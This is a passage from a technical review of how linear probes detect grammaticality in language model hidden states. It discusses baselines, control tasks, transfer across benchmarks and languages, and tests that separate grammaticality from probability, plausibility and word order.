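| Shuffled labels | Fit the same probe to randomly reassigned labels | The score is due to chance or to the procedure |
| Control task | Fit the same probe to labels that depend at random on word identity | The probe can memorize words |
| Word counts | Classify sentences by which words they contain | Vocabulary |
| Word-sequence counts | Classify sentences by their short sequences of words | Familiar or unfamiliar sequences |
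| String probability | Score the same sentences by log-probability | The probe does no better than the model's output |
| Untrained network | Fit the same probe to a model with random weights | The model's design and input are enough without training |

For each comparison, Li and Kim fit 100 probes with real labels and 100 with shuffled labels, then test whether the real ones are significantly more accurate. With so many repetitions, even a tiny difference can be significant. If accuracy varies by two points between runs, a difference of 0.6 points is enough to pass a single test. Their other requirement, a five-point margin, is therefore harder to meet.

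How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* is a useful model here.

The probes in that 2026 paper predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position, so that position still predicts success in the shuffled data. The equivalent for sentence pairs is to swap the two labels in randomly chosen pairs, so that every pair still has one sentence with each label.

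Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorizing words. They use the term selectivity for the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control.

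| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The small network is barely more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorizing, which is a good reason to use linear probes. The first layer has higher accuracy, but the second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

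*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the control gives a word such as "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. It argues that the control therefore rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble a linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74% on such a control, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The hidden states contain word identity, so a high control score can reflect that information as well as the probe's ability to memorize.

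*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a standard check and takes a high value to mean that the hidden states encode the property. That conclusion is too strong for grammaticality, because a probe that detected misplaced capital letters in shuffled sentences could be highly selective without memorizing any words.

A baseline that uses only word counts scores at chance on properly matched shuffled pairs, so its main use there is to catch mistakes in how the pairs were built. Word-sequence counts are a stronger baseline. In tests by Conneau and colleagues, they detected swaps of neighbouring words but scored below chance when a random noun or verb had replaced another. Researchers therefore have to run this baseline separately on each kind of change.

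An untrained network is a useful baseline because even random weights mix information from different tokens. *No Training Required* (2019) used a similar baseline to find out how much trained sentence encoders added. It built sentence vectors by passing trained word vectors through random networks.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) shows why the baseline matters. It studies sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often have a language model describe what activates each feature, then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap and colleagues applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and with random weights.

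In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every token. The random models' features may therefore have been easy to describe because they responded to particular words. Another measure supports this explanation. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline.

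Their result concerns descriptions of features, so it doesn't show that a grammaticality probe would work on a randomly initialized model. But testing this would take little compute. All 25 of Li and Kim's models are trained, and nine of them are Pythia models, whose untrained weights are public. Fitting a probe to the hidden states of those untrained models would show how much of the separation depends on what the models learned.

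## Testing the probe on violations it was not trained on

A probe can score well on new sentences from its own dataset because it has learned something specific to that dataset, such as a template or a word that is always wrong there. A transfer test checks for this by applying the probe, without retraining, to sentences that involve other rules, come from other datasets or are in other languages.

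Suppose the two sentences in each pair differ by g + q, where g is the effect of grammaticality, which is the same in every dataset, and q is a quirk of the dataset. A mass-mean probe trained on dataset A has the direction g + q_A. Its scores for the two sentences in a pair differ on average by |g + q_A|² if the pair comes from A, and by (g + q_A)·(g + q_B) if it comes from dataset B. The second difference reduces to |g|² if g, q_A and q_B are all at right angles to each other.

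Suppose g has length 1, each quirk has length 2, and the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Paired accuracy is then 99% on A and 67% on B. If B's quirk is the exact opposite of A's, accuracy on B falls to 9%. BLiMP contains a case like this, where two datasets have opposite correct answers for the choice between "that" and "who". If A and B share no g and their quirks are unrelated, accuracy on B is 50%.

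Probes for truth have failed in this way. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUCs above 0.95 on the type of statement they were trained on, but one trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on other types. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several tasks. Most of these probes failed on the other tasks, and their directions mostly had little in common.

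Good transfer is more informative than bad transfer, because a probe can transfer badly even when a shared direction exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so one direction covered them all, even though some of the single-type probes had missed it.

### From damaged text to three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on sentences with randomly inserted, deleted or scrambled words and tested them on three English benchmarks that contain very different errors. BLiMP has sentence pairs built from templates. CoLA has 10,657 example sentences from linguistics publications, each with its own label and most of them unpaired. SyntaxGym has 2,412 sentences in small sets, such as the four combinations of "farmer" or "farmers" with "knows" or "know".

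The table gives the approximate lowest and highest scores among the six models. String probability here means the average log-probability per token.

| Test | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, paired accuracy | 0.75–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

The probe beats string probability in every row, and by more on AUC than on paired accuracy. The CoLA result is most relevant to the objection that people can judge a sentence on its own, because there the probe has no partner sentence for comparison. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, with a few solved examples in the prompt. The probe's yes-or-no decisions were more accurate than the models' answers on all three benchmarks.

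SyntaxGym is the hardest of the three, perhaps because so many of its sets are crossed, so detecting individual words doesn't help.

The advantage in paired accuracy is less certain than it looks. Warstadt and colleagues reported 81.5% for GPT-2 using whole-sentence probabilities, which is higher than any of these six newer models achieved with string probability. One likely reason is that the newer models' log-probabilities were averaged over tokens. Suppose a grammatical sentence has six tokens and a total log-probability of −30, and its partner has seven tokens, because the tokenizer splits the wrong word in two, and a total of −33. The grammatical sentence is about 20 times as probable, but its average is −5.0 per token against −4.7, so the ungrammatical sentence gets the higher score. Wang and colleagues chose the average because they found it performed better than the total. That may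 well be true for unmatched sentences of different lengths, but within a minimal pair the total is the more natural measure.

### Which rules transfer best

The scores vary widely between rules. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the best overall BLiMP scores, next to the accuracy of individual people reported by Warstadt and colleagues.

| Phenomenon | Probe, AUC | Probe, paired | String probability, paired | People, paired |
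|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within noun phrases | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Agreement of reflexive pronouns | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Irregular verb forms | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Words such as "ever" | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Verbs and their subjects and objects | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| What a pronoun can refer to | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
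| Words that take an infinitive | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Gaps left by question words | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Islands | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Words for quantities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Omitted nouns | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The probe does best when a single word has the wrong form, as in "that chairs" or "Aaron broken the unicycle". It does worse on rules about how distant parts of a sentence fit together, such as islands and the gaps left by question words. Random insertions and deletions often leave mismatched words side by side, so the training data may have contained more errors of the first kind.

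The low score on omitted nouns, which linguists call ellipsis, is more surprising, because these pairs differ only in word order, as did about a third of the probe's training pairs. One ungrammatical example is "Brad passed one museum and Eva passed several big". Short word sequences are misleading in these pairs. The model that predicts each word from the previous four chose the grammatical sentence only 37% of the time, so a probe that relied partly on local familiarity would also do badly. But the probe must have learned more than local familiarity, because it does well on reflexive pronouns and on words such as "ever", where the same four-word model scored slightly below chance.

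String probability has higher paired accuracy than the probe on omitted nouns and reflexive pronouns in all six models. However, the probe has a higher AUC than string probability in 71 of the 72 combinations of model and phenomenon, and the same AUC in the other.

### A handful of neurons

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of a model a probe needs. They joined the hidden states from all layers into one long vector, calling each number in it a neuron, and fitted a probe with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Unlike the squared penalty, this pushes most weights to exactly zero. They raised the penalty until between 0.5% and 0.01% of the weights were nonzero, then fitted an ordinary probe to the remaining neurons alone. As a baseline, they fitted ordinary probes to 30 random sets of neurons, each the same size as the selected set.

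A probe limited to 0.01% of the neurons uses roughly four in the smallest model and 15 in the largest. These probes still worked well on BLiMP. Probes on random neurons also worked, though less well, and the gap widened as the number of neurons shrank. The selected neurons came from many layers but were concentrated in the last.

Random sets of ten neurons scored above chance, which is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that grammaticality might be localized to a handful of neurons. If only a few neurons held the information, a random set of ten would almost always miss them and score at chance.

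A weak signal spread over many neurons would explain the random sets better. Suppose each neuron on its own ranks 55% of pairs correctly, and the neurons' errors are independent. Ten of them together would rank about 65% correctly, and 100 about 90%. Real neurons are correlated, so the gains would level off sooner. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) found a similar pattern in image models, where a probe that used a random 20% of the neurons in one layer came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe that used them all.

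The selected neurons carry more information about grammaticality than most neurons do. But a probe's success with them shows only that they are enough to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. The other neurons may contain the same information, and the model may not use the selected ones for anything related to grammar.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* looks for localization of each grammatical rule by listing the most responsive 1% of neurons for each of BLiMP's 67 datasets and comparing the lists. Two random lists would share about 1% of their neurons.

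| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two datasets on agreement within noun phrases | 69% |
| Two datasets on subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two datasets on reflexive pronouns | 23% |
| Datasets on different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| An agreement dataset and a non-agreement dataset | 6–8% |

No neuron in any of the seven models is on all 67 lists. The most widely shared one, in a Gemma model, is on 52. These results are evidence against a small set of all-purpose grammar neurons, but a general direction could still exist, because a direction can combine thousands of neurons that each contribute too little to reach the top 1% for any particular rule.

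### Every dataset against every other

Wang and colleagues trained their probes on a mixture of errors, so the probes may have picked up several separate signals. Li and Kim ran a stricter test. They trained each probe on a single BLiMP dataset and checked whether it could detect the errors in another. They used the 40 datasets with marked critical regions, which gives 1,600 combinations of training and test data for each of 25 models.

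A combination counts as a success if it has both a statistically significant advantage over shuffled labels and a margin of at least five points. At the final token, the success rate ranged from 7.8% of combinations in Pythia-14m, the smallest model, to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of these combinations cross from one phenomenon to another, for example from reflexive pronouns to islands. When Li and Kim left out the combinations within a phenomenon, the success rate at the final token fell by 2.2 points on average. The fall is small partly because only 212 of the 1,600 combinations, or 13%, are within a phenomenon. With an average success rate of 55.9%, it implies that about 70% of the combinations within a phenomenon succeed, compared with about 54% of the rest, so transfer between phenomena is less frequent but still common.

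Accuracy shows the same pattern. Probes were more accurate within a phenomenon by an average of 6.6 points at the final token and 14 points at the critical region. Fewer probes succeeded at the critical region, but those that did were more accurate than the ones that succeeded at the final token. One interpretation is that the hidden state at the error mostly reflects the kind of error, and that by the full stop the model has turned this into a weaker, more general signal. The sentence-final states also share a punctuation mark, which may make them easier to compare.

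No model showed a signal at the token before the critical region. This is partly true by definition, because Li and Kim based the five-point margin on the scores at this token, but even the highest of those scores fell well short of the margin.

Some of the transfer may come from surface resemblance, since BLiMP's templates share a vocabulary and many produce sentences of similar length. Li and Kim measured how similar each pair of datasets was in sentence length, vocabulary and average hidden states. Probes transferred better between similar datasets, but after the researchers removed the effect of similarity, the estimated accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled-label probes.

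### A reliable signal without a clean boundary

In a separate experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on a mixture of examples from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, then tested them on all 67 BLiMP datasets. The number of datasets on which the probes succeeded ranged from nine (13.4%) for Pythia-14m to 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. For every model except Pythia-14m, they succeeded on at least 27.

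If probes with shuffled labels are right 50% of the time, a probe that is consistently right 56% of the time counts as a success, so a success rate of 94% does not mean an accuracy of 94%. For the five models with the strongest signals, the successful English probes had an average accuracy of 66.6%, which means they mislabelled about one sentence in three.

These accuracies come from classifying single sentences with a fixed threshold, which is harder than choosing between the two sentences in a pair. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, an accuracy of 66.6% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73. That is within the range Wang and colleagues found on BLiMP, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline figures make them look. In both studies, grammaticality shifts the score in a consistent direction, but the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical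 sentences overlap heavily.

Li and Kim also compared the probe with string probability on the same pairs. The difference in paired accuracy ranged from 13.4 points in favour of string probability to 6.9 points in favour of the probe, and the probe tended to do better in larger models. The result also depended on the rule, as the probe did better on some datasets in nearly every model and string probability did better on others in nearly every model. These results are less favourable to the probe than those of Wang and colleagues. The simpler probe, the fixed choice of the last layer and the different measure of string probability could all contribute to this.

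### The effect of model size

Larger models have a more general signal. Across the 25 models, which have between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, size accounts for 59% of the variation in success rates at the final token and 51.5% at the critical region. Accuracy within a phenomenon exceeds accuracy across phenomena most clearly in the small and medium-sized models, which suggests that they may have learned separate checks for separate rules.

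Much of this trend may come from the very small models. The five models with the strongest signals have three to eight billion parameters and don't include the three largest models. The results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that size matters less above about one billion parameters, the size of their smallest model. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same paired accuracy on BLiMP as the one for Llama-3.2-1B and a slightly lower AUC on SyntaxGym. OLMo-3-7B does worse than the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B on all three benchmarks. Model families also differ in their training data and design, so comparing models across families can't isolate the effect of size.

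### Other languages

Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on six other languages without further training. The table shows AUCs for the weakest and the strongest of the four models they used.

| Test language | Llama-3.2-1B, string probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, string probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
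| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Transfer is clear in Gemma-2-9B, and strongest for Swedish, a close relative of English. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe has almost no advantage over string probability in Dutch, Italian, Japanese or Chinese. Paired accuracy is available only for Chinese and Dutch. It is higher for the probe in Chinese. In Dutch, string probability has the higher paired accuracy in all four models, with 0.86 against the probe's 0.84 in Gemma-2-9B and larger gaps in the other three.

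Probes trained on the other six languages transferred poorly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the only model tested this way, none of the 30 combinations had an AUC above 0.60. Five were at 0.50 or just below: Dutch to Russian, Dutch to Japanese, Italian to Chinese, Russian to Chinese, and Chinese to Italian. The researchers suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text. But the probes' training data also differed, since these probes learned from each language's benchmark and the English probe learned from a large collection of damaged sentences. Training probes on Russian or Chinese text damaged in the same way would make the comparison fair.

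Li and Kim tested their five strongest models on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. They first trained and tested probes within each language, and the successful probes had an average accuracy of 61.4%. Probes trained on English succeeded almost as often as these within-language probes in the Llama models, but far less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. When Li and Kim tested all combinations of the six languages, including English, some combinations failed in some models. Li and Kim link the Llama models' success to explicitly multilingual training, but this can't fully explain it, because Qwen3-4B had multilingual training too.

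When a probe trained on one language fails on another, the two languages may still share a signal, because the probe itself may be poor. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes for subject–verb agreement on XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, and tested transfer between all 272 ordered pairs of 17 languages. Transfer was worse between languages with less similar syntax (the correlation between accuracy and syntactic distance was −0.66). However, four of the probes didn't work even in the language they were trained on.

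| Language | Accuracy on the probe's own language |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 37.5% |
| Urdu | 43.3% |
| Turkish | 49.3% |
| Arabic | 49.7% |

These are four of the five languages whose syntax is most distant from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakens to −0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Leaving them out also narrows the range of distances, which alone weakens a correlation, so Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes. A Hindi probe's failure on Finnish isn't evidence of poor transfer if the probe also fails on Hindi. Li and Kim first tested probes within their own language, which guards against this mistake.

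Shared representations of particular grammatical categories could partly explain the cases where transfer does work. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features for number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Many of these features were active in several languages, and when they removed only the multilingual ones, the accuracy of classifiers for the categories fell to nearly chance across languages.

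The neuron lists in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* are consistent with this account. In one Gemma model, the lists for subject–verb agreement overlap by 72% between Czech and Serbo-Croatian and not at all between Tamil and Breton. Languages with similar syntax tend to share more of these neurons. A common representation of number would help a probe detect agreement errors in a new language, but it would not by itself explain transfer to Chinese, whose verbs don't change to agree with their subjects.

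## Ruling out probability, plausibility and unfamiliar word order

A probe that works across many rules and datasets detects a general property, but that property might not be grammaticality. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be less probable than grammatical ones, make less sense and contain unfamiliar sequences of words. A probe that detected any of these differences would transfer between datasets too.

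### Training on improbable grammatical sentences

Li and Kim tested whether their probes detect string probability by turning it into a misleading clue. They used BLiMP and SCaMP, a second English collection with 134 datasets. For each dataset, they trained three kinds of probe on sentences from the other datasets:

- For the misleading version, they took grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%.
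- For the helpful version, they did the opposite.
- For the baseline, they ignored probability.

Suppose a probe learned only probability and was right 60% of the time because grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. The misleading training would teach it to label improbable sentences as grammatical, so its accuracy on ordinary test sentences would fall to about 40%.

Across the 25 models, the misleading version changed accuracy by only −3.19 to +6.12 points from the baseline. Nearly all the probes that had succeeded before still succeeded, except in the smallest models. A probe that relied partly on probability should also have gained from the helpful version, but the largest gain was 1.53 points, and some models lost up to 2.61.

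The effect is small but may not be negligible. The largest drop was in OLMo-2-7B, one of the five models with the strongest signals. Successful English probes in those models are correct about two-thirds of the time, or 17 points above guessing, so a drop of three points would remove nearly a fifth of that advantage.

The experiment also covers only the probability of the whole string. An ungrammatical sentence often contains one very unexpected word, but the string can still be fairly probable if the other words are common. The misleading training might therefore not rule out a probe that detects a single very unexpected word. Implausible sentences test this better, because they too can contain an unexpected word.

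### What a weak correlation shows

Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between their probe's scores and the average log-probability per token. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the sentences in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, from 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA and from 0.09 to 0.30 on SyntaxGym. They conclude that the probe captures something distinct from probability.

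A weak correlation between a probe's output and log-probability doesn't prove that the two are independent. Suppose log-probability is the sum of two unrelated parts, one that depends on which words occur and one that depends on how familiar their order is, and the first has four times the standard deviation of the second. A probe that measured only the familiarity of the order would be measuring a component of log-probability, but its correlation with log-probability would be just 1/√17, or 0.24, which is about what Wang and colleagues found on BLiMP.

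The correlations are also higher than grammaticality alone would produce. Log-probability and probe scores both tend to be higher for grammatical sentences, so some correlation is expected. For Llama-3.1-8B on BLiMP, the AUC is about 0.60 for log-probability and 0.76 for the probe. If the two scores were normally distributed and otherwise unrelated, their correlation would be about 0.08, but it is 0.27. Among sentences with the same label, then, the more probable ones also tend to get higher probe scores.

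A further experiment shows that the probe has access to probability. Wang and colleagues trained a linear model on undamaged sentences from ordinary text to predict the average log-probability from the hidden state at the last token, then tested it on the three benchmarks. R², the share of the variation in log-probability that the predictions account for, was between 0.51 and 0.68. It was between 0.55 and 0.73 when they used the hidden state at each token to predict the average up to that token.

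They also gave the grammaticality probe the log-probability as an additional input, but this didn't consistently improve its performance. Either log-probability adds no useful information or the probe was already using it, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

On the benchmarks, the probe separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability does. A noisy copy of string probability would do worse, so this result is more informative than the correlation. The probe could still be measuring probability corrected for the influence of word choice. Li and Kim's experiment doesn't rule this out either, because they selected sentences by uncorrected probability.

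### Grammatical but implausible sentences

"The actor won the battle" is less likely to be said than "The actor won the award", but it is just as grammatical. Wang and colleagues tested their probe on three sets of such pairs, totalling 2,430 sentences. String probability separated the plausible sentences from the implausible ones much better than the probe did.

The probe did worse than string probability on the plausibility pairs, the reverse of the result on grammaticality benchmarks. This is more impressive because the probe was trained on sentences with words inserted, deleted or scrambled. Those changes damage meaning along with grammar, so a general detector of nonsense would have done well in training. The result is also evidence against the idea that the probe reacts to any surprising word. But the probe could do worse than string probability and still be sensitive to plausibility.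 Many of the pairs are also subtle, and a probe could miss the oddness of an actor winning a battle while still reacting to complete incoherence.

Li and Kim used more extreme sentences. Each kind of contrast in SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version. In the implausible version, every sentence, grammatical or not, applies a verb to the wrong kind of thing. For example, a pair could be "The spoon admires the cloud" and "The spoon admire the cloud". Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both versions.

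If a probe tracked general acceptability, it should reject both sentences about the spoon, and its accuracy should be near 50%. But accuracy was on average only 1.06 points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.57 points higher to 4.34 points lower. When a probe succeeded on a plausible dataset, it also succeeded on the implausible counterpart 90.2% of the time.

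The interpretation depends on how Li and Kim centred the hidden states. If they computed each token's average separately for each dataset, centring would remove any shift that all the implausible sentences had in common.

Suppose grammatical sentences score 4 and ungrammatical ones 0, and implausibility takes 6 points off both. The implausible sentences then score −2 and −6. With a threshold of 2, the probe would classify all of them as ungrammatical. But if centring uses averages from the implausible dataset alone, the threshold becomes −4, and the probe classifies every sentence correctly even though plausibility strongly affects its scores. This result is useful because it shows that grammaticality remains detectable in implausible sentences, but it doesn't show that plausibility leaves the score unchanged.

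### Transfer to other kinds of acceptability

A more direct approach is to test a grammaticality probe on contrasts that have nothing to do with grammar. Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets of this kind from three sources:

- Six datasets contrast events that are probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, with one dataset for each pair of categories.
- Nine use 1,542 sentences that people had rated for properties such as how easy they are to picture or how emotionally arousing they are. All of these sentences had high ratings for grammaticality. For each property, Li and Kim split the sentences at the average rating.
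- Eleven contrast true and false statements, for example about the locations of cities.

They trained probes on each dataset and tested them on datasets of the other type.

| Trained on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | Other properties | 11.2% |
| Other properties | Grammaticality | 11.5% |
| Grammaticality | Grammaticality | 55.9% |

The three rates should be similar if the probes detected general acceptability, and the first two should be near zero if they detected only grammaticality. The results are much closer to the second prediction, but Li and Kim consider 11% too high to ignore. Nearly all the successes came from a few datasets. Transfer was strongest in GPT-2 Large.

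Some of these successes may be accidental. The directions of two unrelated probes are rarely exactly perpendicular, and any overlap can move one probe's accuracy on the other's sentences away from chance. Accidental overlap should push accuracy below chance about as often as above it. Li and Kim count only probes that score above chance as successes, so also counting the probes that score at least five points below chance would help to separate accidental overlap from a shared signal.

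### Removing a shared direction

Li and Kim then tried to remove whatever the two types of probe share. Let θ be the direction of a grammaticality probe and φ the direction of a mass-mean probe for another property, such as plausibility. The part of θ that points along φ is the projection of θ onto φ. Subtracting it gives a new probe:

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / ‖φ‖²] φ

The new direction is at a right angle to φ, the difference between the average hidden states of, say, plausible and implausible sentences. The new probe therefore gives both groups the same average score in the dataset that produced φ.

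They did this in two ways. In one, φ was the average direction of all 26 datasets. In the other, φ came from the single dataset whose direction was most similar to θ, in case averaging had diluted a strong signal. As a control, they set φ to the average direction of 26 grammaticality probes for other datasets.

Removing the acceptability directions made almost no difference, except in some of the smaller models. In the control, removing the average of the other probes left the probes unable to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This shows that the procedure can remove a signal when φ contains it. It is also further evidence that probes for different rules share a direction, since removing the average would otherwise have had little effect.

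But removing one direction can't remove all information about acceptability, because different aspects of acceptability can have different directions. Suppose hidden states have only three dimensions, and plausibility affects the first, ease of picturing the second, and grammaticality the third. Suppose also that a grammaticality probe has picked up all three, and its direction is (2, 1, 3).

| What is removed | φ | Weight on plausibility | Weight on ease of picturing | Weight on grammaticality |
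|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Plausibility | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The average of plausibility and ease of picturing | (½, ½, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

In the last row, θ·φ is 1.5 and ‖φ‖² is 0.5, so the formula subtracts 3φ, or (1.5, 1.5, 0). The resulting probe still gives higher scores to plausible sentences, and now also to sentences that are hard to picture. The subtraction guarantees only that these two effects cancel on average.

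A stricter test would remove all 26 directions at once, so that the probe is at a right angle to each of them. This would leave at least 4,070 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. Even then, the probe might respond to some aspect of acceptability that none of the 26 datasets covers, such as how hard a sentence is to process.

Li and Kim's own summary is suitably cautious. They describe their probes as a composite of grammaticality and acceptability in which grammaticality dominates.

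### Grammatical sentences in another order

Unfamiliar word order is a concern mainly for probes trained on shuffled text. It can't fully explain their success on other tests, because Wang and colleagues' probe detects errors such as "Many girls insulted herself", in which the word order is normal. But it could still account for part of a probe's score. Testing the probe on reordered sentences that remain grammatical would show whether it does.

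Greek has many such sentences. The article, and often the noun, changes form to mark the subject of a clause, so the verb can come before or after the subject. In the relative clause of "The teacher that the student likes is leaving", a Greek speaker can say the equivalent of either "the student likes" or "likes the student" without changing who likes whom.

*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) tested three Greek versions of Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of this kind. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, have the same meaning and are grammatical. The main experiment used 128 sentences generated from templates. At each layer, the researchers reduced the hidden states after the start of the relative clause to four numbers (their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis) and trained a logistic regression to tell the two word orders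 apart.

The classifier beat chance from the early layers onwards, did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. It stayed at chance at every layer when it used only hidden states from before the two orders diverge. A classifier trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked on many other layers, so these layers seem to represent the difference in a similar way.

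Separating two sets of sentences with identical words is therefore not enough to show that a model represents grammaticality, because a classifier can also use the hidden states to tell two grammatical word orders apart. This problem may affect Wang and colleagues' probe more than Li and Kim's. Wang and colleagues read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 11, in the range where the Greek classifier worked well, while Li and Kim read the last layer, where that classifier was close to chance. A probe with access to the full hidden states might still detect the order in the last layer.

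The paper's main claim is that late layers convert the less usual verb-first order into the usual subject-first order. As evidence, it reports that a classifier trained on layers 20 to 31 and applied to early layers labelled 99.3% of verb-first sentences as subject-first. But the classifier also gave that label to 98.0% of subject-first sentences, so its overall accuracy was 49.3%. It may have put nearly every sentence in one class because its threshold doesn't suit the early layers.

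The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it was significantly below 0.5 in several consecutive early layers. The classifier's weights also changed sign around layer 22. These results suggest that the late layers represent the difference differently, but conversion to the usual order is only one possible explanation. The researchers say that confirming this explanation would require intervening on the late layers.

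They acknowledge other limits. The subject-first order is also more frequent, so the classifier may detect frequency instead of structure. The templates may contain leftover clues, and the study covers only one construction in one language. Four summary numbers per layer also describe the hidden states very crudely.

The study also didn't train a probe for grammaticality and check that it scores both Greek orders about the same. A smaller version of this test could use English sentences such as "On the table is the key to the cabinets", which reorders "The key to the cabinets is on the table". If the original sentence scores 10 and a random shuffle scores 2, a score of 9 for the reordered sentence would suggest that the probe detects grammaticality, while a score of 4 would suggest that it mostly detects unusual order.

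### Swapping the chef and the onion

Another kind of reordering keeps a sentence grammatical but changes its meaning. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, and GPT-2 on sentences like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". The results are now historical, but the method of separating word order from word choice is still useful.

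The researchers trained a small neural network, or probe, to tell from a noun's hidden state whether it was the subject or the object of a verb. In most sentences, the noun alone is enough to tell, since "chef" is usually the subject of "chop" and "onion" the object, so the probe's average accuracy was high at every layer. The researchers also looked separately at nouns in unexpected roles. In the early layers, the probe tended to assign these nouns their usual role, and it identified their actual role only from the middle layers onwards.

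The swapped sentences gave the same result. In the higher layers, the probe correctly identified "chef" as the subject of one sentence and the object of the other. Because both sentences contain the same words, the hidden states must reflect word order.

A noun's rough position was not enough for the probes to identify its grammatical role, even though English subjects usually come early. The researchers trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled so that none moved more than two places, which would still have put most subjects before their objects. These probes did well on nouns in their usual roles but were close to chance on nouns in unusual roles.

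These results count against the idea that hidden states record little more than which words occurred. They don't show that a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical orders, because the swapped sentences are grammatical. The swapped sentences are therefore a good control for a grammaticality probe, which should score "The onion chopped the chef" about as highly as the original even though it is much less probable. The study also shows why researchers should report results separately for cases where an irrelevant clue suggests the wrong answer. Those cases are rare in ordinary text, so an overall average hides them.

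### Replacing the words with nonsense

Swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning. Replacing most of its words with invented ones, as in Jabberwocky sentences, removes most of its meaning. If a probe distinguishes "The florps snib a drell" from "The florps snibs a drell", it can't be relying on familiar combinations of nouns and verbs.

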